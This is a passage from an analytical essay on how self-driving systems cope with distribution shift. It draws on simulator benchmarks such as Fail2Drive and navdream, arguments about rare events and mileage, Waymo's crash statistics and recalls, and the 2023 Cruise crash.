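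Other shifts did far more harm. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced success by 81%, and changing from autumn to spring alone reduced it by 85%. Each figure is relative to a model trained in the starting season. The only autumn-trained model in the paper was trained on a single recording, and the spring-trained model performed worst under multiple changes, so the losses may reflect weak models as much as harmful shifts.

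A headline result also mixes comparisons. According to the abstract, going from 5 to 14 training recordings raised mean success under shift by 11.8 percentage points. But this compares a model trained on 5 spring recordings (45.4%) with one trained on 14 summer recordings (57.2%), so the season changed as well as the amount of data. A model trained on 5 summer recordings reached 52.4%. With summer recordings in both cases, the gain from more data is 4.8 points, and the other 7 points come from training on summer recordings instead of spring ones.

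Adding a different kind of training data can improve performance under shift. When Mallak and Maalouf added night drives in the countryside to the BLIP-2 model's training data, its success rate in the city by day rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, while its success rate in the original conditions fell by less than two percentage points. Giving the plain Transformer 16 frames instead of one did not help. With 16 frames, its success rate was 49.2% under shift and only 61% in familiar conditions.

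### Pairs of routes with one difference

Fail2Drive, a benchmark by Gerstenecker and colleagues, separates causes more clearly. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic, but the second adds one of 17 types of unfamiliar situation. The team tested seven learned models and one rule-based program, running each three times.

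| System | Input | Success on ordinary routes | Success on shifted routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
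| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

Performance fell by an average of 22.8% across the seven learned models, and the size of the fall depended strongly on what the new situation required the car to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down a combined score for the four best learned models. This score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that takes infractions into account.

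| Change | Example | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant appears | Roadworks in another lane | −4% |
| The reason to slow down looks different | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | −7% |
| The obstacle to steer around looks different | An unfamiliar object blocks the lane | −34% |
| The car must do something it rarely saw in training | A blocked road requires a long wait | −54% |

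In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales cover the whole width of the road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop in performance of the four systems, but in one case it correctly detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. The standard training scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so they include no examples where waiting is the right response.

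A second scenario puts a large wall across the road. On four of the five routes, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo, which uses a language model to describe the scene and plan, followed the road in the picture and identified a car in it. The picture can't fully explain the failures, because the models also scored zero on the fifth route, where the wall shows plain bricks. TransFuser++ had LiDAR, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images.

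Small changes to roadworks showed which cues the models used. With the traffic cones removed and the large warning sign left in place, PlanT 2.0 fell from a perfect score to zero. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when the warning sign was missing. In the training scenarios, the cones, the sign and the blocked lane always occur together, so the data do not show which of them is the reason to change lanes. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line, even though the mailbox was not in its way, apparently because cones often stand in that position.

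### A failure without high-dimensional input

PlanT 2.0 is the most informative test of the claim that high-dimensional input makes shift harder to handle. Its input is a list of nearby objects with their exact positions, which is tiny compared with a camera image, and it doesn't have to detect those objects from pixels. Yet its combined score fell by 25.0%, more than any other learned model's, and TransFuser++ overtook it on the shifted routes.

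The rule-based program also receives exact information from the simulator, and its combined score fell by only 1.7%. The routes can therefore be solved with such information, so PlanT 2.0's failures come from what it learned to do with its input. The small drop is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the program to handle the new scenarios.

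Performance can therefore drop seriously under shift even without a large ambient dimension d. A large d may still worsen the drop for camera-based models. Even a short list of objects can be arranged in an enormous number of ways.

Models that predict how other road users will move have similar trouble. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, which receive a map and the past positions of vehicles and people instead of images. Human annotators had judged some road users irrelevant. The study held out from training the 15% of scenes with the most of these road users, then deleted those road users before testing the models on the scenes. Errors in the predicted final position were 21% to 27% larger than in familiar scenes. With a random split of the same data, the difference was at most about 1%.

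Part of that increase probably reflects harder scenes, because error also rose by 12% for a simple predictor that the deletions could not affect, since it takes neither the map nor other road users as input. The rest is more likely to come from the shift. Image recognition contributed to neither part of the increase.

### Newer systems on the same routes

Scores on Fail2Drive have risen since the benchmark appeared in April 2026, but the relative drop from ordinary to shifted routes has changed less. *AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, lists newer models alongside the original ones. The best of the newer models, BridgeDrive, succeeds on 95.0% of ordinary routes and 75.0% of shifted ones. That is far better than any of the original camera-based or LiDAR-based models, but its relative drop of 21% is close to the original average of 22.8%.

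AutoAgent0 is a layer of software around an existing driving model, which it leaves unchanged. Separate detectors check the scene, and fixed rules reject plans that look unsafe. If no plan passes, a large vision-language model chooses an alternative such as braking, reversing or going around an obstacle. With this layer, BridgeDrive's success rate on shifted routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%, while its success rate on ordinary routes hardly changed. The vision-language model takes seconds to respond, so the system is not yet practical for sudden dangers.

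The highest scores come from *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). This system also keeps the driving model fixed and adds separate programs for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. Combined with BridgeDrive, it succeeded on 96.5% of all 200 routes, and therefore on at least 93% of the shifted ones.

The team used 68 of the 200 routes to improve the system, so the result is not a clean measure of generalisation. Coding agents studied recordings of the system's failures on those routes and rewrote the added programs. The learned networks stayed the same, but under Fail2Drive's rules the benchmark is strictly a held-out test set. On the other 132 routes, the system raised the success rate of the AutoMoT model from 68.9% to 94.7%. Those routes were easier to begin with and probably include many of the same types of situation as the 68.

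An earlier version, which Huang and colleagues developed on other simulated routes, gives a fairer figure. It raised AutoMoT's success rate across both halves of Fail2Drive from 64.0% to 82.0%, and SimLingo's from 67.2% to 80.0%, so some of the improvement carried over to situations not used in development. The later version's further gains show how quickly engineers can fix a known failure.

### Changing only the appearance

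Many driving tests change appearance and road layout together. Testing a Boston-trained planner in Singapore, for example, changes the buildings, the junctions and the side of the road that traffic drives on, so a worse result would not show which change caused it. Tests on rainy recordings can have the same problem if they were recorded in a different place from the training data.

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces navdream, a benchmark that takes 2,304 situations from recorded drives and uses an image generator to redraw each in ten styles, including heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. The road and the objects on it stay almost exactly where they were, so the correct plan is the same, which makes this about as close to a pure covariate shift as a driving test can get.

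The tests covered three planners. One predicts a path directly, one refines a rough path by removing noise, and one picks the best path from a large set of candidates. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Each planner also had a version trained on frozen features from DINOv3, a recent member of the DINO family, and another trained on images in five other styles.

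| Planner | Loss with its original image network | Loss after training on other styles | Loss with frozen DINOv3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction (LTF) | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Noise removal (DiffusionDrive) | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Choice among candidates (GTRS-Dense) | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Frozen pretrained features nearly eliminated the drop in performance, even though these planners had never trained on a repainted image. DINOv3's pretraining data probably included plenty of snow and old photographs, much as CLIP's included drawings, so the result may again depend on the breadth of that data.

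Keeping the features frozen also made the system more robust to repainting. In a separate test with a smaller DINOv3 model, Wang and colleagues also trained the pretrained network. The score on original images was 86.4 with or without this training, but on repainted images it fell by 7.5%, compared with 2.2% when the features were frozen. Further training on driving data evidently led the network to rely on details of appearance that repainting changed, and testing on the original images alone did not reveal this.

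These percentages are not comparable with the 31% loss that Mallak and Maalouf found for nightfall. The models and scores are different, and navdream is not a closed-loop test, so a bad plan never worsens the model's later view of the road.

A system could also adapt to changes in image appearance while driving. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) made small adjustments to networks as they processed images with fog, altered brightness or noise. Their method compares the network's earlier prediction of where the car would be with where it went, and keeps an adjustment only if it would have improved that prediction. It also favours adjustments that make the network more confident about what the images show.

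On average, this recovered 36% of the lost accuracy in predicting the car's path and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions, but it recovered only 9% of the loss on a broader driving score. The tests used recorded drives with a competent person steering, so the car's actual position was a good guide to where it should have been. If the network were steering, a car that accurately followed a bad plan would end up where the network had predicted, and comparing its predicted and actual positions would reveal no mistake.

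### Seeing and deciding

The benefit of pretrained features in these experiments seems to conflict with SimLingo's poor result on Fail2Drive, since SimLingo is built on a pretrained vision-language model. The likely explanation is that the tests require different abilities. In navdream, and in most of the changes that Mallak and Maalouf made, the road looks different but the car should drive much as before, so a planner needs little more than features that stay the same in snow or darkness. At a blocked road, a model can recognise every object correctly and still fail to wait when it should.

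Producing language did not lead SimLingo to the right driving decision. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it often reported following a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it collided in 87% of these cases. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of SimLingo's language on a standard set of CARLA routes without unfamiliar situations. Generating a description before acting improved driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

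Some failures on Fail2Drive are clearly perception failures. HiP-AD detected deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, more reliably than pigs and crocodiles. TransFuser++ missed some large obstacles that were obvious in its LiDAR data. It also detected a vehicle and then drove towards it at full speed, which is clearly a decision failure, as are all of PlanT 2.0's errors.

*AutoAgent0* added parts of its system one at a time to a driving model named SparseDriveV2 and averaged the results over ordinary and shifted routes. This gives a rough idea of how much each part contributes.

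| System | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a check that rejects unsafe plans | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With alternative manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| With exact scene information in place of detection | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that only rejects bad plans often ends up stationary. Better detection then raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, and alternative manoeuvres added another 9. Exact information about the scene added 7 more, and the paper concludes that perception is the main remaining bottleneck. But nearly 10% of routes still failed even with exact information.

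Huang and colleagues found that decisions mattered more on 62 ordinary CARLA routes, 18 of which they included because AutoMoT did badly on them. AutoMoT alone completed 39 routes. Adding perception and a safety filter raised the total to 41, and the full system, which also plans and carries out manoeuvres, completed 60.

### Free and occupied space

The models seem to have learned separate responses to the particular objects in CARLA's standard scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models do not reason directly about where a car can drive. A driver who understood that solid objects block the way would treat a hay bale, a wall and a badly parked van alike, with or without cones or a warning sign. The models also lack a general fallback, such as slowing down when they cannot interpret a scene.

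In the causal terms of Richens and Everitt, whether something solid is in the car's path is a variable that affects the outcome of nearly every driving decision. A system that coped with all these shifts would have to track it in some form. A network might represent free space internally without using it, so behaviour alone cannot prove that the representation is missing. The difference matters little for safety, but it could change the remedy, since a network that already has the representation would need to connect it to its actions rather than learn it.

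ROSE-Drive has a built-in program for passing obstacles. It measures how far an object extends and where the road's free space ends, then looks for a path between them. The same code can handle different kinds of obstacle because it uses only their measured size and position. This may explain part of ROSE-Drive's success, though the system also includes many other changes.

### From simulators to real cars

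Simulation is most useful for finding causes. No one could safely drive a real car towards a wall painted with a road, or repeat an encounter on a public street with only a few cones changed. Comparing the paired routes shows that particular changes cause particular models to fail, which ordinary driving records can rarely show.

The Fail2Drive results do not measure how often such failures would happen in practice. Half of the routes contain a situation that the team chose because it was unfamiliar, whereas a real driver may go years without meeting a completely blocked road. The 22.8% fall is therefore not an estimate of how much worse a car would perform in a new city. Gerstenecker and colleagues also limit their claims to simulation, arguing that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

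Doing well in CARLA may not even be necessary for a system trained elsewhere to drive well on real roads. A commercial system trained on real roads might do badly in CARLA because the simulator's images look artificial, and still handle a real hay bale well. The models here learned from much narrower experience than a commercial fleet collects. Several imitate a rule-based program in the same simulator, and those that Mallak and Maalouf trained saw at most a few dozen recordings. Commercial developers can also add more sensors, hand-written safety rules and remote assistance.

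Reliance on shortcuts, such as using traffic cones to detect a blocked lane, seems the weakness most likely to carry over from simulation to real driving, since real recordings can contain the same shortcuts. Larger fleets reduce the problem by recording more occasions when cones or a blocked lane appear without the other.

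## What driverless cars on public roads show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Regulators' files describe situations that its cars did not handle properly despite that much experience.

### How rarity slows learning

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that driverless cars are hard to make safe because dangerous situations almost never appear in the data. People in the industry usually call this the long-tail problem. Liu and Feng think what matters is how rarely the informative events occur, not the shape of the distribution.

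Their argument is about the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to adjust each weight. Training computes a gradient for every example in a batch and adjusts the weights using the average. If only one example in a million is informative, about 1% of batches of 10,000 contain such an example, and in the rest the average gradient is noise.

Let p be the probability of the rare event, g the gradient of one weight on one example, μ the true average of g, and S the average of g². With n examples, the variance of the estimated gradient is

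(S − μ²)/n if every example counts, and

(pS − μ²)/n if the gradients of all ordinary examples are set to zero.

Leaving out the ordinary examples reduces the variance to at most p times its value with them included. When p is one in a million, that makes the variance at least a million times smaller.

The result assumes that the gradients of ordinary examples average out to zero, so that only the rare events carry a signal, and that a gradient is typically as large on an ordinary example as on a rare one. If the rare examples also all agree on g, estimating μ to within about 10% takes 100 million examples, including about 100 rare events, when the ordinary gradients are zeroed out, and 10^14 examples when they are not.

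The two assumptions seem unlikely to hold at the same time for a network that is learning to drive. Liu and Feng expect gradients to be of similar size at the start of training, when the weights are random. But the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving then, so the gradients from ordinary scenes do not average out to zero. They may average out later, but by then the network makes few mistakes on ordinary scenes, so the gradients there are small. If they are a hundredth of the size of those on rare events, the variance is about 100 times larger instead of a million times. Liu and Feng's example for the first assumption is a different task, in which a network learns to make simulated traffic behave dangerously. They add that neither assumption has to hold exactly.

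The dimension that matters here is the number of factors that have to coincide, not the number of pixels. If a dangerous situation requires six independent conditions, each present a tenth of the time, it occurs once in a million cases. A seventh such condition multiplies the 100 million examples by 10 and the 10^14 by 100. A crash may also require repeated mistakes. Misreading an object in one frame may do no harm, but misreading it in a long run of frames may cause a crash, and such runs are much rarer than single errors.

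Liu and Feng report that imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one, whereas the usual methods for unbalanced data handle about a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

All these events are in the support of the training distribution P, so the problem is scarce data, which more driving would eventually solve. The assumption that a model learns nothing about rare events from ordinary data also rules out generalisation from ordinary events to rare ones. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among their proposed remedies and point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours.

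### How many miles would prove a car safe

Rarity makes safety hard to measure as well as hard to learn. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the chance of covering n miles without a death would be

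e^(−1.09 n / 100,000,000).

The chance that a fleet with the human death rate would have no deaths falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Travelling that far without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which a fleet with the human rate would reach after about 8.8 billion miles.

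Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the human rate also includes deaths that a given driver didn't cause. The distance required rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

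The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo updates its software regularly, so the current version drove few of the 271 million miles. And 1.09 is an average over every kind of American road, most of which Waymo's cars never use.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are common enough to show much sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. On its safety page, Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and compares the rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same places.

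| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
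| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The driverless cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 that human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that every operator of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human figures come from police records. Waymo leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, which is importance weighting applied to a single factor, location.

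Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82% rarer, and Waymo makes no such correction for them. San Francisco affects the result more than the correction does, since it accounts for over half of the crashes expected of human drivers. For the other four areas together, the reduction is about 73%.

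The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. According to Streetsblog (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction of the three. The two studies count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain the low San Francisco figure. The headline of AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* points to another exception, although Waymo reports an 84% reduction in injury crashes in Austin. There is good evidence for an overall reduction in crashes, but its size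 in any one city remains uncertain.

Quartz (2026) reports a more basic criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison with human drivers therefore covers only familiar places, and the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as the president of IIHS noted. A car whose software is never drunk, tired or distracted could crash much less often than people do on average and still handle an unfamiliar situation worse than an attentive person would.

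The differences between crash types are consistent with an advantage in routine alertness. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer that involved no other road user. They had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up 88 of the 182 injury crashes. Waymo's cars can do less to prevent these when they are in front. Streetsblog reports that they ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

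### Failures in the regulators' files

Many failures do no damage and so don't appear in crash rates. Regulators' files are a better place to find them. The table lists five recalls that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026. For Waymo, a recall means changing the software or operating rules of cars it owns.

| Situation | Filed | Vehicles | Incidents described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations |
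| Flooded roads with higher speed limits | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 |
| Freeway construction zones | Summer 2026 | 3,871 | 13 |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 |
| Police directing traffic by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, decided in June on a recall, and installed new software on every car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

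It did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and is still working on a remedy. The company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

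At least 15 of the 24 incidents in these two recalls happened on three days. Cars in a fleet run much the same software and may meet the same closure within hours, so several can make the same mistake, whereas one person's mistake affects one car. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats incidents as independent. If incidents cluster, a given number of miles without one is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

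**Police directing traffic.** The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car had apparently recognised the signal but no longer followed it once the officer was out of sight. This fits Nayebi's result that an agent that sees only part of a scene must remember whatever its decisions depend on. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

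American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

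Waymo's cars have a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) that the software then sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the new prediction method was introduced.

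Waymo finished installing a software fix for school bus violations on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations in addition to Austin's 19. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

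The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while roughly nine months of school passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, most would still have come after the fix even if the monthly number had fallen by three quarters. A growing fleet would also have increased the share that came after the fix. The count does show that the August software change was not the only cause.

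One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

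### Keeping unfamiliar situations away

Researchers studying OOD generalisation mostly take the test distribution Q as given and try to make the model perform well on it. A taxi company can also change Q by limiting where its cars drive. For example, a car that stays within five urban areas does not need to handle mountain tracks. According to the NTSB, Waymo's cars have Level 4 automation, which means they drive without human help but only in approved areas and conditions.

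Waymo tightens these limits when something goes wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The fault, according to the report, was that the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water". Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo responded the same day with new weather restrictions and changes to its maps. Stopping freeway trips was a similar response. Such measures protect passengers but do not make the model better at handling floods or roadworks.

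Within the permitted area, detailed maps reduce how much the car has to work out from its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as a kind of memory that frees the onboard computer to concentrate on what is new. A map helps least where the road has just changed, such as where a crew has closed a lane. Waymo updates its maps continuously, and its summer remedy included getting better at identifying planned construction zones in advance. When a closure is unplanned, the car still has to detect that the map is out of date.

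Using several kinds of sensor guards against shifts that affect only one of them. Cameras detect signs and traffic-light colours, laser scanners measure shape and distance, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Low sun can dazzle a camera without changing the radar reading. But more sensors do not settle how the car should respond to a lane closed by cones, which the camera images show as closed but the laser scan may show as physically clear.

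Waymo also runs a separate AI system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, much as the safety layers in simulated tests do. This system can reject a path only for problems it can detect. When the driving software is uncertain, it can request help from a person, whose knowledge extends far beyond the car's training data. This works only if the software detects its own uncertainty and the person answers correctly. The car that stopped for the bus in January did request help, but the person answered incorrectly.

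The crash record is therefore good evidence about the whole service but poor evidence about the networks inside it. Waymo chose the distribution that the 271 million miles come from, partly because its cars do well there.

### Simulating events that the fleet has not met

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 to prepare for rare events without waiting for them to happen. The model generates driving scenes that respond to the simulated car's actions. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce camera images and matching laser-scanner data. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and traffic, or turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as Waymo's sensors would record it. Published examples include a tornado, an elephant,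 and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

Simulation with Genie 3 addresses the curse of rarity directly, because an event that occurs once in a million miles can be simulated a million times. It also does more than replay the fleet's own recordings. Genie 3 may have learned what a flood looks like from videos unrelated to driverless cars, much as CLIP learned from drawings on the web.

It is less clear whether simulation covers events that nobody thought to simulate. An unusual object such as an elephant appears only if someone requests it. Waymo can vary scenes automatically, and simulated traffic that reacts to the car can produce sequences that nobody planned. Both methods can produce new combinations of factors already in the simulator, but they can't add a missing factor, such as a new type of road sign or an unfamiliar way of laying out cones. The generator also has its own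 training distribution, and its images may be least accurate for the events that are hardest to check against reality.

The flood in April suggests that simulation is limited by more than what engineers can imagine. One of the simulated scenes that Waymo published in February showed a suburban street submerged in flood water, so its engineers had thought of floods about two months before a car met one that it could not cross. The simulated street was a cul-de-sac rather than a 40 mph road, and Waymo has not said whether it used such scenes to train or test the software that was on the road in April. Still, being able to simulate a flood did not ensure that the cars would stop for one. Roadworks, police officers and school buses are more common than floods, and any list of situations to simulate would include them.

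### Which failures come from shift

Showing that one of these failures was a failure of OOD generalisation requires knowing how the situation differed from the training data, and the public files almost never include this information. Waymo's fleet must have passed many roadworks and school buses, but outsiders cannot tell whether its training data included cones arranged as they were in the Bay Area on 18 May, or a ramp closed in the same way as those in Phoenix. The summer filing also gives no count of the construction zones that cars handled correctly, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the 13 incidents.

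The filings are often just as vague about which part of the system failed. Waymo attributes the freeway incidents to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a bad decision about a scene the car had perceived correctly, and the second a failure of perception. The remedy addressed both. In the flood, the car might have detected the water but misjudged its depth, or it might have had no suitable rule for what to do next.

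The school-bus recall is the clearest case, though it does not fit the usual picture of distribution shift, because school buses had not changed. Instead, the output of Waymo's own prediction software changed, so the part of the system that decides when to make way for a bus began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before. This could be called a shift inside the system, though a programmer might call it a bug that testing missed.

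In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned. The taxi hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which pulling over would normally be the right response. The company recalled 950 vehicles. California suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

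That crash is closer to the textbook idea of an unfamiliar combination. Each element was ordinary, including the response, which would have suited a different kind of collision. Cruise estimated that its cars could have a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have had between 3 and 27 such collisions. Engineers could find and fix the fault from that many, but a network would have very few examples to learn from.
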